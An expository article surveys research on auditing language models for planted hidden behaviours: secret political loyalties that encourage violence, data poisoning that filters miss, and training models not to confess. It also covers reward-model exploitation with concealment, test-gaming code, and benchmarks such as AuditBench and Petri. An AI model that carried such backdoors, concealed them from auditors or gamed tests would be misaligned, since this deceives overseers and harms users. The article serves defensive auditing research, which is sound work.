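| 1.5B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7B | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 32B | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the three base models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best result at level 4 was five of 30 (17%), when the auditor questioned the 7B model directly. With full knowledge, direct questioning of the 32B model succeeded ten times out of 30.

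Knowing the condition likely didn't help at level 3 partly because most of the techniques ask the model to describe its loyalty, while its training taught it to act on one. A model can have a habit without being able to report it. Lamerton and Roger also told their automated auditor that the condition included signs that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher, and a question about secret loyalties gives little sign of either.

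The scoring was also strict, and an answer counted only if it named A, gave the right condition and described the right behavior. This was necessary because models under this kind of pressure often invent loyalties. Even though the judge had the correct description, only 71 of its 106 flags were right, and the researchers removed the other 35 by reading them. An auditor at level 4 has no such description and could not easily tell a real confession from an invented one, so 17% is probably more than she would achieve.

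### What zero out of 30 rules out

Zero successes in 30 tries does not mean that the true rate is zero. The interval that Lamerton and Roger use, the 95% Wilson interval, has a simple upper end when there are no successes:

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{33.84} \approx 11\%.$$

The result therefore rules out only true rates above about 11%. A technique that worked 5% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1%, an auditor would need about 380 answers with no successes.

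Pooling the five techniques gives zero of 150 at each level, which lowers the limit to about 2.5% for the average technique. But the 30 answers for each technique came from ten prompts. If the three answers to a prompt nearly always agree, each technique effectively had ten tries rather than 30, and the limit for a single technique rises to about 28%.

These limits apply only to how often the models show the loyalty under the auditor's prompts. The same models misbehaved about 70% of the time with the users they were trained to encourage.

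Small samples also weaken the positive results. The 7B model confessed in 5 of 30 answers, and its base model confessed in none of 30. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.052 for this difference, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### When the auditor knows everything

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds test conversations with another. They ran it 20 times per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the base models.

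At level 5, Petri played angry, disillusioned supporters of A. The researchers read the conversations by hand and found the loyal behavior in eight of 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, ten with the 7B model and eight with the 32B model. But the 1.5B base model, which had no loyalty training, also gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, so an auditor comparing the two 1.5B models would have suspected the wrong one. Small models will often help with extreme requests no matter who benefits, and the loyal model had been trained to refuse some of them.

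The diluted models were even harder to trigger. They misbehaved in more than half of the researchers' own test conversations but in only three of 60 with Petri, even though Petri was given the politician and the condition. An auditor can evidently have a description of the condition and still fail to produce conversations that meet it. Lamerton and Roger consider this a limitation of their models, which do not misbehave reliably in conversations unlike those in training. If so, the loyalty might also appear less often with real users than the 70% figure suggests. The researchers expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could train a model without this limitation.

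Full knowledge does help to confirm whom a model favors. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place, and A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The fixed techniques gave a similar result, succeeding nine times in 50 for A and two to four times in 50 for the others. Individually, though, these comparisons are weak, with p-values of 0.051 for nine against two and 0.23 for nine against four.

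### Testing every pair

An auditor who can confirm a loyalty by trying the right politician with the right condition could in principle find an unknown one through what Lamerton and Roger describe as a sweep. She lists the possible beneficiaries and conditions, audits every combination, and looks for one where the model misbehaves unusually often.

Testing 200 politicians under ten conditions, with 20 audits per combination, takes 40,000 audits, or 80,000 if the auditor runs the same audits on the base model. Each audit is a conversation of several turns that another model has to conduct and a judge has to read.

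The 1.5B base model shows why she can't leave out the comparisons to save money. Each comparison must also change only one thing. Changing the politician's name shows whether the model would encourage any politician's extremists. Keeping the politician but making the user peaceful shows whether the condition matters. Running the same conversation on the base model shows whether fine-tuning caused the behavior. A sweep across politicians already includes the first of these controls.

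Lamerton and Roger do not discuss a correction for testing so many combinations. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as for the list of politicians earlier, gives 0.000025 for 2,000 combinations. With 20 audits of each model, the fine-tuned model would have to misbehave at least 13 times to pass that threshold, even if its base model never did. The loyal 7B model misbehaved ten times, so the sweep would test the right combination but not flag it.

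A shorter list makes the sweep much more practical. With 25 politicians and four conditions, there are 100 combinations and the corrected threshold is 0.0005. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves 10 times out of 20 and the base model never does, the probability is about 0.0004, just below the threshold. If the base model misbehaved even twice, the probability would be 0.014, far above it.

A two-stage search would probably be better. The auditor could first run 20 audits of the fine-tuned model on each of the 100 combinations and keep those with at least five bad answers. If each harmless combination drew bad answers 10% of the time, about four of the 99 would pass by chance, while a real loyalty with a 50% rate would pass more than 99% of the time. She could then run 100 fresh audits of each model on the five or so remaining combinations. This would take about 3,000 audits in total, and the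 final comparison would need a correction for only five tests. The method would not work on a model like the 1.5B one, whose base model complied so often that nearly every combination could pass the first stage.

### How long the list is

Lamerton and Roger think brute-force search would take too much compute even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. They suggest starting with the most plausible candidates and grouping similar conditions.

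*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), which the two wrote with Joe Kwon and others, is more optimistic. It argues that a secret loyalty has to favor a specific actor, which gives defenders a workable starting point that emergent misalignment doesn't offer. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, says a thorough evaluation would test the model for loyalty to a prioritized set of possible beneficiaries, in situations where their interests are at stake and with matched controls.

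For a large general-purpose model, the list of likely beneficiaries may be short, because few people have both the means and the motive to corrupt such a model. The list would include governments, large companies and the developer's own executives. The agenda mentions that in July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain why its Grok 4 model consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk would have been among the first names to test, though xAI said the behavior was unintended.

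Hosted fine-tuning is different because anyone can be a customer, and a customer may want to help anyone. But the provider knows who the customer is. If a fund manager pays for a pension assistant, the manager's own funds are the obvious ones to test. A smear is harder to trace this way, since a false story about the mayor could benefit any of her rivals, and the customer may not be one of them.

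A short list of beneficiaries also still leaves testers to search over conditions. The condition might be a political view, a phrase, a date, a language or a combination of these, and nobody can list them all. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the politician but not the condition yielded at most 17%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about conditions. A sweep is feasible if testers can guess roughly what kind of situation a corrupt customer would care about, as they reasonably could with elections or pension advice, but hopeless if the condition is arbitrary.

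Testers could save some effort by first trying one politician from each party or political family. That might have exposed the model trained without counterexamples, since it also favored politicians like A. It would not have worked on the three main models or the three diluted ones, because across them the judge recorded at most one conversation in which a model favored the wrong politician.

### Looking in the training data

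A provider of hosted fine-tuning can look for candidates in the customer's training file instead of guessing. Lamerton and Roger tested a simple version of this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each diluted file and asking it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the file | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
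|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These counts are very small, so the downward trend could be partly luck. One of three is compatible with a true share anywhere from 6% to 79%, and five of seven with a share from 36% to 92%. Still, a decline is what one would expect. The monitor gave its top rating to exactly two ordinary conversations in each sample, so as poisoned conversations became rarer, they made up a smaller share of the top-rated ones.

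If the samples were representative, they contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave the top rating to nine of these (about 40%) and to six of the roughly 278 ordinary ones (about 2%). At those rates, in a file of 10,000 conversations with ten poisoned, the monitor would flag about four poisoned conversations and 216 harmless ones. That would be a poor filter, but a person reading the flagged conversations in random order would need to read only about 44 on average to reach the first poisoned one. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single such example would justify an investigation. It would also reveal the politician and the condition, which no audit at levels 1 to 3 identified.

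The monitor did well because the poisoned conversations showed an assistant blatantly encouraging political violence, and there is hardly an innocent reason to train a model on that. A false claim about a mayor would look much less alarming, like the hostile answers about Clinton that OpenAI's filter let through.

A provider could look for repeated subjects as well as alarming content. If it counted the names in each training file, a mayor who came up in 30 of 2,000 examples would probably be among the most common. The provider could then ask the finished model about her. Most of the frequent names would be innocent, such as a company's own products, but the tester would have a short list from the file and wouldn't have to guess which names to try.

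### Data that never mentions the subject

Counting names works only if the training data contains them. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a model can become fond of a person, a country or a religion from training examples that never mention it. The examples are short, ordinary answers to general questions, written by another model that already had the preference. The researchers don't know exactly what transfers the preference, but they suspect faint patterns of wording that different models associate with the same subject.

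The researchers tested 11 defenses that work on the data. Filters that look for unusual word counts and filters that use a language model as a judge never caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Similar filters removed 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did little better than chance. Even a judge that knew the method and the target caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of judge had caught every poisoned example in several older types of attack, so the filters themselves were reasonable.

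The preference also survived the filtering. After the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favorites. It still named him in 64% after the fully informed judge filtered the data, and in 60% after another model reworded every answer in the data.

The method's strength depended on the share of the file that was poisoned, and in the main experiments the whole file was. That is realistic for a dishonest customer, who writes the entire file, but less so for an outsider who slips a few examples into an honest company's data. The method also planted a preference, which is much simpler than encouraging extremists under a particular condition. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they trained took far more examples to teach than a fixed response to a fixed phrase, so there may be a limit to what such faint patterns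 can teach. Draganov and colleagues did make a preference depend on a cue in the question. They did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything in the data.

Testing the finished model partly made up for what the filters missed. When Draganov and colleagues asked models simple questions, such as what their favorite thing was, a judge found something odd in every test of a model with an unconditional preference, compared with 30% of tests of an unaltered model. The questions were much less effective when the preference depended on a cue.

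### Whether more safety training would remove it

A provider that suspects a hidden loyalty but can't find it might try to train it away. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that behavior tied to a trigger can survive ordinary safety training. Training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught it to hide the behavior better. Such training is likely to be least effective against a narrow loyalty, because a provider that doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training, and a model learns little about situations it never sees. Methods that reward a model for following written principles could also broaden a loyalty if the person writing the principles wanted that.

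Lamerton and Roger conclude that providers will probably need to monitor training data and examine models' internals, as well as question the models. *LoyalLens*, an early hackathon project by 2vane, reports that internal activations clearly separate a loyal model from a neutral one, provided the tester has a control model trained on nearly identical data.

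## Searching models for planted behaviors

Researchers can measure how well a search method works by testing it on models with a known planted behavior. Lamerton and Roger already knew which loyalty they had planted when they searched for it. In a stricter test, one group plants a behavior and another group, which knows nothing about it, tries to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a game of this kind at Anthropic. One group gave a hidden goal to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. AI companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgments to score the chatbot's answers. The group taught the chatbot that reward models make 52 mistakes, all invented, such as scoring any recipe more highly if it contains chocolate. It then trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of them. The chatbot also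 exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly, and it learned not to admit this.

Four teams then investigated the model. After a period of free exploration, each team received one example of the odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list the other examples. Three teams had white-box access, so they could read the model's internal activations as well as talk to it, and they also had a sample of its training data. The fourth team had black-box access, so it could only talk to the model. Only the first three teams found the hidden goal.

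The training data seems to have decided the outcome of the game, because a small part of it openly discussed the invented mistakes. The post *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that the fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviors, looked at which internal features became active, and followed them to the documents that discussed the mistakes. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning worked just as well with the same sentence.

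Four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters most. If the teams were equally good and one was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. A customer's training file also may not contain anything that explains what is wrong with the model.

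The chatbot's symptoms were also easy to see. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe, and a few conversations turned up many other oddities, so the teams mostly had to explain behavior they could already observe. Anyone who saw a few of the news chatbot's lies about the mayor could guess what was wrong, but the lies are hard to find because most conversations contain none.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, read its internals and analyze the data. The agent won 42% of the time. This win rate is more precise than one from four human teams, but it still describes only one model.

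### Fifty-six models to search

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors show up in most conversations, such as flattering the user or steering the conversation toward an emotional bond. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favors Russia's interests when the conversation turns to policy.

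The researchers trained four models for each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The demonstration models learned from conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The description models learned from documents reporting that testers had seen the fictional assistant behave that way.

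The training against confession was necessary because many models admitted the behavior when asked. Before this training, according to a March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the description models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration models on about 9%. The weaker form of the training used only answers that contained no confession. The stronger form also used confessions labeled as answers to avoid, and it lowered the rates to about 2% and 1%. All 56 models still showed their planted behavior more often than the original Llama did.

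### How the investigating agent works

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It is told that the target has a planted behavior but not what the behavior is. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold multi-turn conversations, and it keeps a log of its suspicions. It is instructed to change one detail at a time and compare the answers, as a human tester would.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must cut its list of guesses to at most ten. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the list with the true description of the planted behavior. The run succeeds if any guess captures that behavior, but vague guesses don't count.

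Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set and 11,648 in all. The averages over 896 runs are fairly precise, but the results for a single model are much less so. An agent that fails in all 16 runs may still have a true success rate of up to about 19%, by the interval that Lamerton and Roger used.

A commenter on the forum version of *AuditBench* asked the researchers why ordinary chat did so well. The commenter suggested that this was partly because one correct guess in ten is a low bar, and partly because the training against confession worked on many behaviors but not at all on others.

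| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-message generation or prefilling, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-message generation with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
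| A version of the model steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

### Letting a helper write many prompts

Three of the methods in the table resemble techniques that Lamerton and Roger tried on their loyal models. Text completion drops the chat format, prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, and user-message generation has the model write what the user might say next. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use all three, but an outsider testing a finished product often can't.

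When the agent had to write each prompt itself, none of the three methods improved on ordinary chat. They helped once a second copy of Haiku wrote the prompts. The agent can give the copy a hint, such as "politics", and ask for 20 or 100 different prompts. The target model answers each one briefly, and the agent reads all the answers.

The coverage calculation suggests why a batch helps. If one prompt in 100 meets the activation condition and the model then misbehaves 70% of the time, an agent sending 20 messages of its own would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A batch of 100 would raise the chance to about 50%. A good hint would raise it further, because more of the prompts would concern the right subject.

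It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from variety alone, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a helper that wrote varied prompts for unusual formats but none that did so for ordinary chat. Without the helper, the unusual formats achieved almost nothing. The target's answers in a batch stop after 128 tokens, which is probably too short to reveal a fault that develops over a long conversation.

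### Petri and its default scenarios

Petri, the automated auditor from the loyalty study, is a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. For each short written scenario a tester supplies, an auditor model holds a conversation of several turns with the target, playing the user and any other part the scenario requires. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as how concerning it is. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 scenarios, run on 14 leading models, drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse.

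For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 of Petri's default scenarios three times each, which gave about 318 conversations per model. They gave the investigating agent the 50 that the judge rated most concerning or bizarre. With these conversations, the agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than with ordinary chat alone.

The researchers blame Petri's default scenarios, which were not written to cover every behavior that might cause concern. Most of them offer the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. A model that is lenient toward Anthropic's researchers can go through a sabotage scenario without encountering any of them. The default scenarios therefore have the same weakness as a refusal benchmark, although the conversations are much longer and more varied.

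The selection of transcripts may also have hidden evidence. Even if a scenario happened to include a policy question, a mildly pro-Russian answer would probably rank below a dramatic refusal to be shut down, and the agent would never see it.

A tester can write other scenarios. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri special instructions for each level of auditor knowledge, which led it to play angry supporters of the relevant politician. But a tester must already know a good deal about the fault to write a scenario that meets the condition for triggering it.

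### Behaviors that are always on and behaviors that need a situation

The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through ordinary chat because these behaviors appear in nearly every answer. Ordinary chat often failed to produce three behaviors that depend on the situation: loyalty to Russia, praise for Anthropic's researchers, and hiding messages in text that the model takes to be training data.

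The results for individual behaviors show that the distinction is not quite so simple.

| Behavior | When it appears | Models | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | A user might harm animals | All four | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | A user makes a mistake | All four | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
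| Is skeptical of AI regulation | Specific legislation comes up | One description model | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (varied text completion) |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only praise | The user is one of them | One description model | Rarely | 15 of 16 (varied user messages) |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only praise | The user is one of them | One demonstration model | Rarely | 14 of 16 (varied user messages) |

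Concern for animals also depends on the situation, yet ordinary chat exposed it in 94% of runs, probably because the agent's own questions often touched on animals and a model that holds back information is easy to notice. To catch a model that agrees with mistaken users, the agent has to make mistakes on purpose and perhaps insist on them. Petri's longer conversations did better there. So the chance of finding a conditional behavior depends on how often the agent's usual questions meet the condition, as well as on how rare the condition is among real users.

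The loyalty to Russia is hard to detect because the agent has to raise a policy question that affects Russia and then recognize a subtle preference in an answer that may look like ordinary analysis. It is still easier to detect than the behavior of Lamerton and Roger's model, which would misbehave only if the user had also voiced extreme views.

The praise for Anthropic's researchers most resembles the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study, since it depends on who the user is. The model had trained on conversations with these researchers, so when the agent had it write a variety of user messages, some of the invented users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then claimed various affiliations itself and found that the model consistently praised only Anthropic's staff.

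In the loyalty study, having the model write both sides of a conversation revealed nothing until the auditor knew the politician. One difference from AuditBench is that scoring in the loyalty study required a full description of the loyalty, while in AuditBench a mention of Anthropic was a lead for the agent to follow up. The number of prompts also differed, with up to 100 in each batch in one study and ten prompts run three times in the other.

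The share of the training file that concerns the behavior probably matters too. In AuditBench, half of the conversations used to train a demonstration model dealt with the planted behavior. Suppose instead that 30 of the 2,000 training examples for the town's news chatbot concerned the mayor. If the user messages it invented followed the same proportions, a batch of 100 would contain one or two about her, which might not seem odd to an investigator, since the chatbot serves a local news site.

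### Descriptions are easier to uncover than demonstrations

Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behavior in 51.3% of runs on description models with the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on demonstration models with the stronger training.

A description model was trained on thousands of statements about its own behavior, so it can produce similar ones. Its training against confession covers what it says as an assistant. Continuing a raw document is closer to its original training, and it may write another report about the assistant and its odd habit. With varied text-completion prompts, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of its runs on description models with the weaker training against confession and in 82.6% of its runs on those with the stronger. A demonstration model was trained on examples of the behavior but not on descriptions of it, so an investigator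 usually has to get it to show the behavior.

The chatbot in the auditing game was also partly a description model. One of the researchers commented on their post that 2.4% of the texts the chatbot wrote from an empty prompt contained information about the reward models' supposed mistakes. A set of 100 such texts would include at least one disclosure about 91% of the time. The researcher adds that the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's much larger pretraining data.

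For hosted fine-tuning, the demonstration models are the better guide, since customers upload prompts paired with answers. The four groups of models in AuditBench are the same size, so the agent's overall success rate of 58.0% with varied text completion implies an average of only about 31% on demonstration models. With ordinary chat alone, the agent did about as well on the demonstration models trained less strongly against confessing. On those trained more strongly, nine of the 12 added tools made the agent do worse than with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

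A customer who damages a model by accident won't have trained it to avoid confessing. That may not make the damage much easier to detect, because the demonstration models confessed on only about 9% of test prompts even before that training.

### Why good tools did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They collected the tool's output on each model and had a judge decide whether it would point an investigator toward the planted behavior. In a second test, a model read all the output at once and made ten guesses at the behavior. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

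The agent often ignored its tools or used them badly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. The same method reliably exposed several behaviors in description models when the helper wrote the prompts, but the agent found these behaviors on its own in only about 15% of runs. When the agent prefilled answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have used anyway.

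Some tools also misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, it then tested ideas from Petri that it hardly ever considered on its own, such as that the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering the target toward honest answers by altering its internal activations was worse, because the target often admitted to faults it did not have. Such false confessions waste an auditor's time and make true ones harder to believe.

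In other cases the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. A tool that reads internal activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

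The judge in the standalone test knew the planted behavior and only had to recognize evidence of it, while the agent had to work out the behavior itself. A tool's developer, like the judge, knows the behavior and can easily overestimate how useful the output will be to someone who doesn't. The researchers also adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession, which may have inflated the tools' results on models of that kind.

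The results favor a fixed routine over letting the agent decide when to use a tool. A provider could run the same batches of varied prompts on every model and have the agent read the answers, so that coverage doesn't depend on the agent's choices. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way tools are packaged may matter less as agents improve.

The tools that read or alter internal activations helped less overall than the varied prompts did. On description models with the weaker training, they raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three points. This surprised one commenter on the forum version, because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but had done nothing to hide the behavior from tools that read the models' internal activations.

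### No harmless models to test

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the agent's instructions say so. The benchmark contains no harmless fine-tuned models, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behavior in one. The instructions also encourage the agent to keep uncertain suspicions and to finish with close to ten if the evidence supports that many. The agent would probably report several suspicions even about a harmless model, such as a bank's honest assistant.

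If a provider ran the agent on 1,000 jobs, ten of which produced models with a hidden fault, and the agent made ten guesses per job, the provider would have 10,000 guesses to check. At the success rates for varied text completion, the agent would have identified the fault in between three and six of the ten bad models. Repeating the search would find more faults but also produce more guesses to check. Another 16 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding, at least once, the behavior that the agent found through ordinary chat in one run out of 16, but they could produce as many as 160 guesses about that model alone.

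Some of those guesses would describe real oddities that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, and fine-tuning added new ones. In the first version of their models, many of those with the stronger training against confession kept writing after their own answers and invented a reply from the user. An error in the training data had caused this, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An honest customer could make the same sort of error, and an agent looking for hidden behaviors might well report the result as one.

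A smaller Anthropic study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), did include harmless models. A person and an automated agent audited five models together. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, so they were easier to catch than a model with a narrow fault. With only two harmless models, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 66%.

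## An auditing agent that compares a model with its base

An investigator who can question only the fine-tuned model has trouble telling which of its oddities came from fine-tuning. If the model names nearly every dog in its stories Barnaby, somebody may have planted the habit, the training may have caused it by accident, or the base model may already have had it. A provider of hosted fine-tuning still has the base model, so it can check the last possibility by asking that model for the same stories.

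Behavioral diffing makes this check systematic by pairing the two models' answers to many prompts and counting how often each kind of difference appears. A single pair is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because a model rarely answers the same question in the same words twice.

The comparison works only if some of the prompts trigger the misbehavior. If none asks about the mayor, the pairs of responses won't include the model's lies about her.

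The other difficulty is that customers want some of the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. Suppose a bank has an assistant fine-tuned to give shorter answers, use the bank's product names, and avoid jokes, but the assistant also steers pension savers toward one expensive fund. A comparison could turn up all four differences, though the bank intended the first three. According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, earlier comparisons with the base model fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors are looking for.

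### From paired answers to a list of changes

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only the ability to send prompts to both models. They sent each model the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in a sentence, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more dangerous advice".

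They checked each sentence on 500 new prompts, since a pattern found in one set of answers may be luck. For prompt $i$, a judge model gave a verdict $J_i$. The verdict was 1 if the behavior appeared more strongly in the model that the sentence named, −1 if it appeared more strongly in the other model, and 0 if the sentence did not apply. With $n$ prompts, the two scores are

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i: J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i: J_i \neq 0\}}.$$

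Frequency is how often the difference shows up, and accuracy is how reliably it points to the right model. One test used a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes models misaligned more broadly. The method's description was that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This description applied to 17 of the 500 prompts and pointed to the right model each time, for a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. A judge guessing at random would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 tries.

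Kempf and colleagues kept the two scores separate because a combined score can hide a rare fault. Earlier work subtracted wrong verdicts from right ones, which gives the harmful advice a combined score of 17. A trivial difference that applied to 499 prompts, with 258 right verdicts and 241 wrong, would get the same score, although guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

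The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the base model. A provider would see both findings in the same list, and the shorter answers would affect far more prompts than the dangerous advice.

The method did worse in a second test, on a version of Google's Gemma that another group had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It missed this assumption entirely, and instead reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers, sometimes broke off or repeated itself, and made up more facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the WildChat prompts gave the model any reason to show its assumption, and that it never stated the assumption in its answers to them.

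Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the behavior of interest. For hosted fine-tuning, a provider could draw them from the customer's own file. If 1.5% of the news chatbot's training examples concerned the mayor, 1,000 prompts in the same proportions would include about 15 questions about her, which might be enough for the lies to form a group of their own. But the 500 new prompts would include only seven or eight such questions, and the chatbot would lie in about five of its answers. A judge that guessed would get all five right one time in 32, so the tester would need more questions about the mayor to be sure.

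### An agent that writes its own prompts

In *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the comparison to an agent because a fixed set of prompts can't follow up on a clue. The agent writes prompts, receives up to five answers per prompt from each model, and has at most ten turns to find and confirm a difference. The team instructed it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, starting from a different prompt each time.

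When both models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference. The researchers then gave one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. Nothing else about the model changed, which makes this an easier task than auditing a real fine-tune. The agent was generally better at identifying the changed behavior than the condition that triggered it. In one run it got the French rule almost exactly right.

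The agent had more trouble finding behaviors triggered by rare conditions. None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling error, so the agent had to think of including one itself. In one run on a model that switched to British spelling after such an error, it instead reported a difference in how the two models answered "Are you Gemini?".

The team also compared this agent with a nearly identical one that saw only the altered model. The alterations were slight, such as changing the indent width in Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one pair of runs, it found the indentation change but not the connection with animals. The other agent reported that the model reused the same few names in its stories, including Barnaby for dogs and cats. Without the base model, it could not check whether that habit was new.

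When the team tried its agent on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, the agent also missed the assumption, though asking the model what to wear to a wedding could have revealed it. The agent found instead that the model wrote plainer answers, left out the reminder that it was an AI, and explained its code less. Google DeepMind considers this a failure of the test model, whose training had changed more than its makers intended. That is a fair point about how to evaluate auditing agents, but customers' models have side effects too, and a provider's agent would have to find misbehavior among them.

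### Giving the agent the training file

The training file may show which differences the customer intended, and it can suggest what to ask the models. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, both models, the file and six tools. The agent could view training examples one at a time or have another model read the whole file and point out suspicious ones. It could also send a prompt to both models and compare the answers, and write and run Python code. It could run HEx-PHI, the refusal benchmark, either as written or with the requests rewritten to match a pattern it had noticed in the file. At the end it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

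The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, eight of them harmful. Two of the eight were trained on insecure code, which in one case appeared only with a trigger. Most of the others answered dangerous requests only when the requests were in a form taught by the training file. The five harmless models were trained on general instructions, rated chatbot answers, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

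The table shows the share of harmful audits flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Plain benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, plain benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
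| Data, questions, summary of the whole file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Without the file, comparing the two models' answers was almost useless. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught 1.4% of the harmful audits, about what guessing would achieve. The agent had no way to know which form of request would make the models differ, and they often didn't differ on ordinary requests.

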